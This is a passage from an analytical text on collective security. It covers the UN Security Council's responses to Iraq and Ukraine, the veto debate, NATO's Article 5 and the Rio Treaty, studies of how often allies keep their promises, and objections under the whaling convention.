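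### Iraq and Ukraine

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, none of the Council's permanent members wanted to protect Iraq. The Council demanded withdrawal within hours and imposed a mandatory trade embargo four days later. In November it voted twelve to two, with China abstaining, to authorise states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Yemen voted against, and the United States promptly cut its aid to Yemen. More than thirty countries joined the coalition, but over half a million of the troops were American. An American general and a Saudi general commanded the coalition's forces, and the Council asked only for regular reports. Other governments paid most of the cost of the American effort, so states that did not want to fight could contribute money instead.

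The embargo on Iraq came close to the complete break in trade that the League Covenant had promised. Iraq sold mainly oil, much of it through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and both countries closed them. William Webster, the director of the CIA, told Congress in December 1990 that the embargo had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports. Yet Iraq was still in Kuwait after more than five months, and a ground war then drove it out in four days. Longer sanctions might have worked, as some American senators argued at the time, but Kuwait would have remained under occupation while the coalition waited.

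The Council has continued to authorise willing states to use force instead of commanding forces of its own. In November 2025 it approved a stabilisation force for Gaza on this model, with Russia and China abstaining.

That was impossible when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because Russia had a veto. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution that would have deplored the invasion. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly, its first use of Uniting for Peace since 1982, and the Assembly condemned the aggression by 141 votes to 5. The Assembly later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set up in 2023.

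A self-selected coalition imposed the penalties. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several others restricted trade with Russia and froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Many states that had condemned the invasion did not join them. India, which had abstained, increased Russia's share of its crude oil imports from about 2 percent to more than a third. Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew again the following year.

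Western governments had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, so deterrence by punishment failed. The veto's contribution is harder to judge. A binding embargo would have given India and China a legal reason to stop buying Russian oil, but both had strong economic and political motives to continue, and no Council decision could have forced them to stop. Removing the veto would not have made other governments willing to fight a nuclear power either. Before the war began, the United States had ruled out sending troops to defend Ukraine. Weapons from individual governments helped Ukraine far more directly than anything the UN did, by making it harder for Russia to win.

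### The argument over the veto

At the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter, US Senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy. The great powers would not accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. American oil sales to Italy had already shown the harm that could result from leaving a great power outside the organization. The veto also prevents a majority from committing the UN to war against a great power.

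The five permanent members have all stayed in the UN, while Japan, Germany and Italy left the League. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war, but this is weaker evidence for the veto, because nuclear weapons gave both a stronger reason for restraint. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea when the government in Beijing had no seat at the UN. This fits the argument for keeping great powers inside, although a seat might not have stopped China from intervening once American troops approached its border.

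Critics answer that the veto exempts the states best able to do harm and lets them protect their friends. Security Council Report counts 18 drafts on Syria that Russia vetoed after 2011, ten of them together with China. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. The United States has vetoed more drafts than any other member since 1970, mostly to protect Israel. TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'* reports that in September 2025 the United States blocked a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza against the votes of the other fourteen members, its sixth such veto in two years.

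The danger of a great-power war can justify a veto over military action against a great power, but it hardly justifies a veto over a call for a ceasefire, which obliges nobody to fight. Some states made a similar point at San Francisco when they tried to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. The veto also does not stop powerful states from using force on their own. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without asking the Council for authority because it expected Russia to veto the request.

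### Vetoes and reform up to late 2026

From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes against 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two, from private meetings, are not officially attributed to any country. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989. The 1990s had the fewest vetoes of any decade, but members cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, more than in the previous 25 years.

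These counts omit drafts that sponsors abandoned or weakened because they expected a veto. In April 2026 a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which the war over Iran had largely closed to shipping, would at first have authorised force. The sponsors removed the language on offensive action after Russia, China and France objected, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. Russia and China still vetoed the draft, although eleven members voted for it. A draft can also fail without a veto. A Russian text calling for an end to the fighting in the Middle East won only four votes, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East*.

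In September 2026, Russia and China also vetoed a panel to monitor sanctions on Iran. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October Russia blocked an American draft on Western Sahara and a rival Russian draft then failed for lack of votes, so the mandate of a 35-year-old peacekeeping mission ran out the next day. Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad fracasó en designar al próximo Secretario General* (2026) reports that on 30 November Rebeca Grynspan won eleven of fifteen votes to become secretary-general but could not proceed because two permanent members, one of them the United States, opposed her.

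Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. It had held 21 such debates by late October 2026, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026). Permanent members have attended to defend their votes, but the Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and the debates have not made vetoes rare. By March 2026, 130 states had endorsed a voluntary code of conduct against voting down credible action on mass atrocities, but Britain and France were the only permanent members among them.

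Abolishing the veto would require two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, to ratify a Charter amendment. The Charter already requires Council members to abstain from some votes, but they have mostly ignored this duty since the 1950s, and it does not apply to votes on enforcement. IANS's *UNGA President stresses UNSC reforms in a 'make-or-break moment' for UN* (2026) reports that talks on enlarging the Council had not produced a negotiating text by January 2026.

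### Whether collective security can work

The political scientist Inis Claude argued in *Power and International Relations* (1962) that collective security requires governments to regard aggression anywhere as a threat to themselves and give up their freedom to choose whom they will fight. It also requires power to be spread widely enough that no state can resist all the others. Claude thought the UN's founders had never tried to build such a system against great powers. On his reading, they designed the veto to stop the Council from acting in a clash between those powers, when collective action might have started a world war.

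Richard Betts, in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* (1992), found collective security close to circular, because it works best when the major powers are already at peace. He also warned that governments could turn a local war into a general one by honouring their promises. Korea and Kuwait are weak evidence against him, since in both cases the United States had its own reasons to fight and the UN made it easier for others to help.

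John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) focused on trust. A state that relies on collective security must believe that others will risk their soldiers to defend it, and it may not survive if they don't. Mearsheimer expected governments to hesitate for ordinary reasons, such as friendship with the aggressor, hope that other states would bear the burden, or disagreement about who had started the war.

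Charles and Clifford Kupchan replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that critics were attacking an unusually strict version of collective security. States can meet regularly, as the European powers did after the Napoleonic Wars, and organise resistance when a state breaks the peace, without promising automatic help. Even if several members stay out, the remaining coalition may be larger than one made up only of states that feel directly threatened. Members can also keep their own armies, so they need not be defenceless if the arrangement fails. The Kupchans added that the major powers must hold broadly compatible views of what international order is acceptable.

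That condition held reasonably well over Kuwait but not at all over Ukraine. It also makes the Kupchans' position closer to Betts's than it first appears, although he would doubt that regular meetings do much to produce such agreement. The Kupchans are right that a loose system can add partners to a coalition with few drawbacks, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for defence.

Ukraine's experience shows the risk that concerned Mearsheimer. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, whose launch codes Moscow controlled. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.

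## NATO and the Rio Treaty: mutual defence with national control of forces

The assurances Ukraine received in 1994 did not include a promise to fight. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of the United States, Canada and thirty European countries, come closer to promising this. They commit to help any member that is attacked, but each decides what help to send and keeps command of its own forces. The Rio Treaty, which the United States and Latin American countries signed in 1947, lets a two-thirds majority order sanctions, but each member still decides whether to use force. Both treaties therefore deter an attacker only to the extent that it expects the members to choose to fight.

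### What Article 5 promises

Under NATO's founding treaty of 1949, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them. Article 5 requires each ally to assist the victim at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The duty to assist is binding, but each ally chooses the form of assistance. An ally could meet this duty by supplying ammunition and imposing a trade embargo if it honestly judged these to be enough, but it would find it much harder to argue that doing nothing was sufficient.

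The European members had wanted a stronger commitment. In the Brussels Treaty of 1948, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised one another all the military and other aid in their power. A December 1948 draft of the North Atlantic Treaty called for whatever military or other action "may be necessary", without specifying who would decide what was necessary.

In February 1949, senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg objected to the draft because they feared it would commit the United States to fight without a vote in Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. Connally, who had defended the UN veto at San Francisco, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Vandenberg was its senior Republican. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had to satisfy them because the treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The final text let each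 ally judge what action was necessary but kept the mention of armed force that the Europeans wanted. Article 11 added that allies would carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

This concession probably did little to reduce the alliance's reliability, since no wording could have forced a president to send troops, and without it the alliance might have lost its strongest member. Article 5 is also firmer than most of the promises the United States made later. Storm (2023) notes in *Measuring alliance reliability* that nearly all bilateral American defence treaties require the parties only to "act to meet the common danger" through their constitutional processes, and don't specify how, when or on what scale.

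### Consensus and the invocation of 2001

Every ally sits on the North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus, without a vote. Officials usually circulate a draft with a deadline, and it passes if no ally objects in time. Any ally can therefore hold up a decision, as Turkey and Hungary did when they delayed Sweden's membership until March 2024, almost two years after it applied.

If each of the 32 allies agreed independently with probability 0.95, as in the earlier numerical example, they would reach consensus only 19 percent of the time. In practice they reach it much more often, partly because they bargain in private until objections disappear and because governments that depend on American protection seldom oppose Washington alone. An outside attacker also has no seat on the Council, unlike Italy at the League or Russia at the UN.

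The treaty is less clear on whether allies need consensus before Article 5 applies. The think tank CEPA reads the article as requiring all allies to vote on whether an armed attack has occurred. The Council would normally make such a finding, but the text can also mean that the allies agreed in 1949 to help whenever an attack occurred. Under that reading, a deadlocked Council would not release any of them from the duty. An ally also does not need the Council's permission to help. As NATO points out, Article 5 rests on the right of individual and collective self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which an attacked state may ask others for assistance.

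The allies have invoked Article 5 only once. On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Council agreed that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad. American officials presented evidence that it had, and the Council confirmed its decision on 2 October. The allies then granted eight American requests, which included intelligence, access to ports and airspace, and radar aircraft. Seven of these aircraft, with crews from thirteen countries, patrolled American skies until May 2002.

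This help was modest, but the United States did not want much more. It ran the first phase of the war in Afghanistan itself, with partners it had chosen. Arguments with allied governments over bombing targets in Kosovo had frustrated its commanders in 1999. Allies did much more after August 2003, when NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan. The force peaked at about 130,000 troops, and more than 1,000 soldiers from countries other than the United States died in the war. Each government that sent troops made its own decisions over many years, and these commitments went well beyond what the 2001 vote required.

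### The Rio Treaty: binding sanctions without binding force

The Rio Treaty, signed two years before NATO's founding treaty, treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. It also covers attacks by one member on another, and the text published by the Organization of American States (OAS) obliges members to try to settle their disputes with each other peacefully. The treaty is therefore partly a system of collective security.

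Members of the Rio Treaty decide on collective action by a two-thirds majority, but none has to use force without its consent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inter‐American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*. Other measures, from recalling ambassadors to cutting off trade, bind even the members that voted against them. Members in a dispute with each other may not vote, so an accused state cannot block its own punishment. The treaty therefore provides for mandatory sanctions with no veto, which neither the League nor the UN did.

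Members first used this power in August 1960, after agents of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo tried to kill the president of Venezuela. They voted nineteen to none to break diplomatic relations and stop selling arms to the Dominican Republic. They later extended the embargo to oil and trucks. They lifted the sanctions in 1962, after Dominican conspirators assassinated Trujillo.

In a second case, in July 1964, members voted fifteen to four to break diplomatic relations with Cuba and stop most trade, after Venezuela found Cuban weapons intended for guerrillas. Bolivia, Chile, Uruguay and Mexico voted against. The first three complied, but Mexico refused and kept its embassy in Havana, and no member punished it. The two-thirds rule made the sanctions hard to end. In 1974, twelve members voted to lift them, two short of the fourteen needed. Several members had already restored relations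 by the time they all agreed in 1975 that each could decide for itself.

The voluntary part of the Rio Treaty was weaker still. In 1982 Argentina asked for help under it after Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands. Members supported Argentina's claim to the islands by seventeen votes to none, with the United States and three others abstaining, but none joined the fighting. Two days later the United States, the treaty's strongest member, announced that it would support Britain. Britain had no claim to NATO's help either, because Article 5 does not cover the South Atlantic. When members keep control of their forces, a pact's military threat depends on what its strongest member wants.

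### Making a discretionary promise credible

Governments can make a promise to fight more believable by making it harder, in advance, for themselves to stand aside. The most visible way is to station troops where they would be among the first attacked. Acheson told senators in 1949 that the North Atlantic Treaty would not require the United States to send large numbers of troops to Europe, but President Truman sent four divisions there after North Korea invaded the South. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city, but that its destruction would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. NATO has kept multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states since 2017 for the same reason, and an invader of Estonia would probably kill British soldiers on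 the first day.

The battalions are too small to stop an invasion, so they deter by threatening a wider war. In war games that the research organisation RAND published in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals within sixty hours. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubt that small forces deter at all. An attacker may expect to seize territory before help arrives, and the deaths of a few hundred soldiers may not push their government into a war it would rather avoid. Larger forces avoid much of this problem because they also deter by making an invasion less likely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial.

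Joint planning gives allies another reason to take part. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American officer, controls national troops only after their governments transfer them to him, and only for agreed tasks. The defence plans that allies adopted in 2023 assign particular units to particular areas. A government can still refuse to send its unit, but its neighbours would then lack forces they had counted on.

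Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, argues in Good Authority that shared bases and training make it easier for allies to fight together and give them more incentive to do so. A public legal promise also puts their reputation at stake. A study by Leeds and two colleagues of alliances and military disputes from 1816 to 2000 found that states whose alliances required close peacetime coordination were 23 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute than states whose alliances required little (Rice University, *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers*, 2015). That may be partly because governments coordinate most closely with the allies they already intend to defend.

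A leader who does not defend an ally may also suffer politically at home. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment with representative samples in the United States, Britain, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Participants read about an invasion of an unnamed country. The researchers varied whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, how much the participants' own country had at stake and how costly intervention would be. A formal alliance affected support for sending troops. Answers about a fictional war may not predict what voters would accept in a real one, particularly against a nuclear power.

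### Allies that held back

President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. In March 1966 he announced that France would leave NATO's integrated command and that foreign troops and headquarters had to leave France by April 1967. France remained bound by Article 5, so it had in effect opted out of the alliance's joint military command but not its commitment to mutual defence. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium and lost French airfields and supply routes that it would have needed in a long war. In 1967 French and NATO commanders agreed on how French troops might fight alongside allied forces, but only if the French government decided to take part. France did not return to the integrated command until 2009.

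In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, it asked NATO to plan the defence of Turkey against Iraqi retaliation. On 10 February France, Germany and Belgium blocked the request because they thought approving it would treat war as inevitable. Turkey then called for consultations under Article 4, which any ally can do when it feels threatened. On 16 February the allies moved the matter to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, on which France had not sat since 1966. Germany and Belgium withdrew their objections, and NATO sent radar aircraft and missile defences to Turkey.

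The dispute delayed help for Turkey by weeks but did not prevent it. The Netherlands was willing to send air defence missiles by itself, and Germany supplied some of them while still objecting at NATO. Allies that want to help can usually do so without the Council. But the public quarrel would have been more dangerous if the threat had been a Russian invasion instead of a few Iraqi missiles. Turkey used its own discretion soon afterwards, when its parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

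In Afghanistan, allies limited their help after they had agreed to give it. Governments attached caveats that restricted where their troops could go and what they could do, and commanders had to work around dozens of them. Germany kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north, while British, Canadian, Danish and Dutch troops fought in the south. Denmark lost 43 soldiers, about as many per head of population as the United States. In 2006 allies agreed to relax the caveats when other troops needed rescuing, but each government still decided what counted as an emergency. Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats* (2012), found that coalition governments tended to restrict their troops more than presidents or single-party governments did. The Dutch coalition collapsed in 2010 over whether to extend the country's mission, and Dutch troops went home.

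Caveats reduce the share of members who act in the deterrence condition, even when every ally has agreed to take part. Counting the participating countries therefore overstates the force a commander can use. Governments may restrict their troops less in a war in Europe than they did in Afghanistan, because many of them would be defending themselves.

### The American commitment in 2025 and 2026

Europeans doubted American protection before Donald Trump's presidency. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, according to the research institute IGCC.

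Trump made the promise of mutual defence sound more conditional when he told reporters, on his way to the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, that Article 5 had numerous definitions. At the summit, the allies largely accepted his spending demands, according to WTOP News' *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026). They agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and security by 2035, including 3.5 percent on core military needs. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European allies that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, but then dropped the threat.

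The war with Iran caused another quarrel when several European countries restricted American forces' use of their bases. In July, Trump called it "ridiculous" to maintain current American support for NATO (CNA, *Trump says 'ridiculous' for US to maintain current support for NATO*, 2026). He later claimed to have tested the allies' commitment deliberately (Shrivastav, *President Trump Questions NATO Allies' Commitment*, 2026). Article 5 did not oblige the allies to help, because it does not cover attacks in the Middle East. But Trump treated support there as something they owed in return for American protection in Europe, which made that protection depend on more than the treaty.

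American troop numbers fell, though less than European governments had feared. El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin* gives an official count of about 78,000 personnel in Europe on 30 September 2026, down from about 90,000 two years earlier. Earlier estimates put further cuts at up to 25,000, but by November officials expected about 5,000, partly because Washington welcomed higher allied spending, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* reports that the US government then postponed the results of its review of these forces, and that allies expected them in 2027.

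Congress has also made deep troop cuts harder. Before the number of American troops in Europe can stay below 76,000 for more than 45 days, the defence secretary and the American commander in Europe must assess the effects, the administration must consult the allies, and the Pentagon must report to Congress and then wait 60 days. A cut of 5,000 from September's level would trigger this procedure, which would slow a withdrawal but not prevent it.

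The United States withdrew troops even from allies that had met the spending target. Apps (2026), in *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries*, reports that several hundred American soldiers had quietly left Estonia by July, and it was unclear when they might return. The Baltic states and Poland, the only allies to have reached 5 percent, had believed that doing so would secure lasting American military backing.

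On 2 December 2026, when a reporter asked Trump whether he was committed to defending allies under Article 5, he said the allies "know what has to happen" and turned to spending. Three days earlier, according to the Polish president's office, Trump had reaffirmed his commitment to the article by phone. ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026) also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called NATO stronger than ever the day the reporter asked. Russian missiles had fallen on Polish territory a few weeks earlier. Poland has indicated that it would send soldiers to the Baltic states without waiting for Article 5, according to N1's *Trumpa pitali hoće li Washington braniti saveznike u NATO-u*. This suggests Poland does not want its response to depend on consensus or on Washington.

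NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, says the alliance deliberately keeps some ambiguity about Article 5. Uncertainty about which acts would trigger a response can discourage small provocations. Doubt about whether the strongest ally would respond weakens deterrence, but the doubt may have to be severe before deterrence fails. The United States accounted for roughly 60 percent of allied military spending in 2025. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 and a full allied response would impose a penalty of 200, with the United States also contributing 60 percent of that penalty. If the other allies were certain to fight, they would impose a penalty of 80 without the United States, and deterrence would fail only if the attacker put the chance of American participation below one in six. It would fail at a much higher probability of American participation if the attacker expected other allies to follow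 the United States in staying out.

### How often allies keep their promises

Early studies found that when war tested alliances, states honoured them only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued that these studies had ignored what the allies had promised. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many do not require allies to fight. Leeds and colleagues checked whether each treaty applied to wars from 1816 to 1944 and, if it did, whether the allies had done what it required. By this measure, allies kept their commitments 74.5 percent of the time.

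According to Storm, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the same approach to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, used updated data and several coding rules, and estimated that members fulfilled their commitments in about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war.

| Study | Period | Agreements counted | Honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
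| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several types, including promises not to attack | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

The higher figures partly reflect promises that are easier to keep, since refraining from attacking a partner usually demands less than fighting for one. The 14 percent figure represents six honoured commitments out of 43, whereas the rate for defence pacts before 1945 works out at about 61 percent. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly among alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. The Arab League accounts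 for seven of the broken commitments in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list. Removing all seven raises their rate only to 17 percent, so the League cannot explain most of the fall.

The dataset's definition of help probably matters more. It counts an ally as having fought only if the ally contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. It records the United States as having broken its defence commitment to Taiwan in 1958, when Chinese forces fired almost 475,000 shells at islands that Taiwan held near the mainland. Yet the United States supplied missiles for Taiwan's fighter aircraft, escorted its supply boats and landed artillery that could fire nuclear shells. China declared a ceasefire, and Taiwan kept the islands.

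It also records the Rio Treaty as broken in 1969, when El Salvador invaded Honduras. No other member sent an army, but the OAS obtained a ceasefire within days, and El Salvador withdrew after other members threatened sanctions. These cases count as failures only if a defence pact's success requires the other members to go to war.

As with sanctions, the recorded cases are a poor sample, because states usually don't attack a country whose allies they expect to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allies would fight 95 percent of the time in 80 dependable alliances and 30 percent of the time in 20 doubtful ones. If challengers attack 5 percent of the dependable alliances and half of the doubtful ones, they test four dependable alliances and ten doubtful ones. Allies would honour about 49 percent of those 14 commitments, but would have honoured 82 percent if all 100 had been tested.

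The actual tests were similarly unrepresentative. Storm calculates that war tested only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53 percent of those active before 1945. NATO is not on Storm's list of tested alliances. The attacks of September 2001 do not count as a test because al-Qaeda was not a state.

Nieman and Gibler point out that allies in peaceful regions rarely break their promises because they rarely have to keep them. An unbroken promise therefore does not necessarily show that an ally is reliable. NATO's record before 2001 is consistent with strong deterrence, but also with a Soviet government that never wanted to invade Western Europe.

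### Whether defence pacts reduce attacks

A better test of deterrence compares how often states are attacked with and without an alliance. Johnson and Leeds's *Defense Pacts* (2011) did this with agreements from 1816 to 2001. It found that states that entered a defence pact were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Governments choose their allies, however, so the result may partly reflect which states form pacts. States often seek a pact when they fear an attack, which would make pacts look less effective than they are. Strong states may also avoid promising to defend countries likely to need it, which would have the opposite effect.

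Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers questioned the result and argued that defence pacts can provoke conflict. Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their finding survived many of the critics' changes to the research design. James Morrow reanalysed both teams' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and found signs that each team was right about different cases. Pacts appeared to deter when the two sides had a recent history of conflict or alliance, and to provoke only when they had neither.

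Russia and the West have such a history, so Morrow's result suggests that NATO deters Russia more than it provokes it. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which had no defence pact with the West, but has not invaded a NATO member. This contrast is only suggestive. NATO admitted the Baltic states in 2004, when Russia was weaker and on better terms with the West, and Russia might not have attacked them even if they had stayed outside NATO.

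## Whaling and fishing commissions: the right to object

Members of the commissions that regulate whaling and fishing can exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting to it, whereas NATO allies cannot exempt themselves from the duty to help a victim of attack. An objector that ignores the rule commits no breach, so the other members have no legal ground for punishing it. In each of two disputes, one over a worldwide ban on commercial whaling and the other over halibut quotas off Newfoundland, a single government acted on its own to put pressure on the objectors.

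### How the procedure works

The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member has one vote. An annex called the Schedule sets the rules on seasons, protected species and catch limits. Members can amend it with three-fourths of the votes cast.

A change normally takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies governments of it. If any government objects within that time, the change is delayed another 90 days for everyone. Other governments can then object until the end of this second period or until 30 days after the last objection made in it, whichever is later. The change then binds every member except the objectors, which stay exempt until they withdraw their objections.

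The extension protects members against a competitor's opt-out. A government may accept a lower catch if every other government does the same, but not if rivals can take the whales its fleet leaves. *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, in the International Environmental Agreements Database, records an early example from 1951, when Australia objected to a paragraph on sperm whales. The other changes took effect on 18 November, but the objection delayed that paragraph until the following February.

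Members have two other ways to avoid a rule. A government can issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit, and it can leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January of that year. The Commission cannot penalize anyone, and each government prosecutes its own whalers.

For decades the Commission also depended on governments to report their catches honestly. Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed roughly 180,000 whales from the late 1940s to the 1970s that their government did not report. The Soviet government could have objected openly to the rules its fleets were breaking, but that would have warned competitors and given them time to object too. Secret hunting let Soviet whalers exceed the limits while others kept to them.

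### The moratorium and American pressure

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to Statista, and more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s. By 1982 the annual catch was far smaller, largely because the most valuable species had become scarce and whale oil had lost its markets. Many governments with no whaling industry had also joined the Commission. In July 1982 members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season. The 78 percent of votes cast in favor was just enough to pass the ban. If the Commission had required consensus, any of the seven opponents could have blocked it.

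Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, although Peru soon withdrew its objection. Catch records from the International Whaling Commission show that the other three killed 6,176 whales under their objections in 1986, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. These were 92 percent of all whales reported killed, so the moratorium did not at first restrict most of the world's whaling.

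Two American laws exposed countries to penalties even when they had used a legal right to object. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allows the president to ban fish imports from a country whose nationals undermine an international fishery conservation programme. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the American government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if the commerce secretary certified that the country was undermining the whaling convention.

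The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved the Soviet fishing quota. The Soviet government announced that it would suspend commercial whaling in 1987. Norway, which faced a possible import ban, announced in 1986 that it would suspend its commercial hunt after the following season. Both countries kept their objections, so they remained legally free to resume commercial whaling.

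Japan's boats caught fish off Alaska worth far more than its whales, and in November 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988 if the United States did not certify it. American conservation groups sued to force the commerce secretary to certify Japan, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had discretion not to. Japan then withdrew its objection in stages over the next two years.

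By 1988 nobody was whaling under an objection. American pressure was probably the main cause, since the three governments gave way soon after penalties or threats and the Commission had no penalty of its own. Weak demand for whale products also made stopping easier. The Commission played a part too, because American law penalized conduct that undermined its rules, which had allowed commercial whaling before 1982.

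The United States soon had less leverage because it was reserving its coastal waters for American boats. Japan's fishing quota there had fallen to zero by 1988. When Japan began killing minke whales in the Antarctic under research permits, the United States certified Japan but did not ban imports of its fish. President Clinton also decided against sanctions after Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993, and no president has banned imports over whaling.

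Norwegian whalers killed 15,375 whales under the objection from 1993 to 2022, or about 510 a year. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, complains that the Commission has said almost nothing about Norway since 2001, although it continued to pass resolutions on Japan.

### Permits, a reservation and an exit

Japan's Antarctic catch under research permits peaked at 866 whales in 2005–06. Australia sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the permits for the programme then under way were not for scientific research. Japan caught no whales there the following season, but then started a redesigned programme and killed 335. The ruling had some effect, since the new programme's target was roughly a third of the old one. However, protest ships had already kept catches well below the old target.

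Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object in time. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland obtained the same exemption as an objector almost twenty years after the deadline for objecting.

Japan could have tried the same manoeuvre, but it left for good. In September 2018 members rejected its proposal to allow some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. It gave notice in December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer rely on the convention's research exemption, and its annual catch fell by about half. Its withdrawal therefore did much less damage than withdrawal from a security treaty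 might.

The Commission's records give these catches, leaving out indigenous and illegal hunting and counting each Antarctic season in the year it began:

| Year | Under an objection or reservation | Under research permits | By Japan after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | n/a |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | n/a |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | n/a |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | n/a |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 270 |

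Statista reports that whalers killed 1,213 whales in 2023. Countries outside the Commission took 294 of these, and members took 550 under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules. Most of the rest were probably legal catches by indigenous communities. The EIA (2024), another campaign group, says Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales from 1986 to August 2024. Whalers killed more than that in a single year in the early 1960s.

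### The halibut dispute of 1995

The whaling convention does not let members allocate quotas to particular ships or groups of ships. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing in international waters off Canada, divides its catch limits among members, who can object to their share.

After Newfoundland's cod stock collapsed in 1992, Canadian officials feared that Spanish and Portuguese trawlers would also deplete the Greenland halibut, or turbot. The EU fleet caught more than 40,000 tonnes in 1994, according to Down To Earth's *A skirmish over fishing rights threatens to scuttle diplomatic relations between Canada*. In September 1994, NAFO members set their first limit for the fish, a total of 27,000 tonnes for all fleets in 1995.

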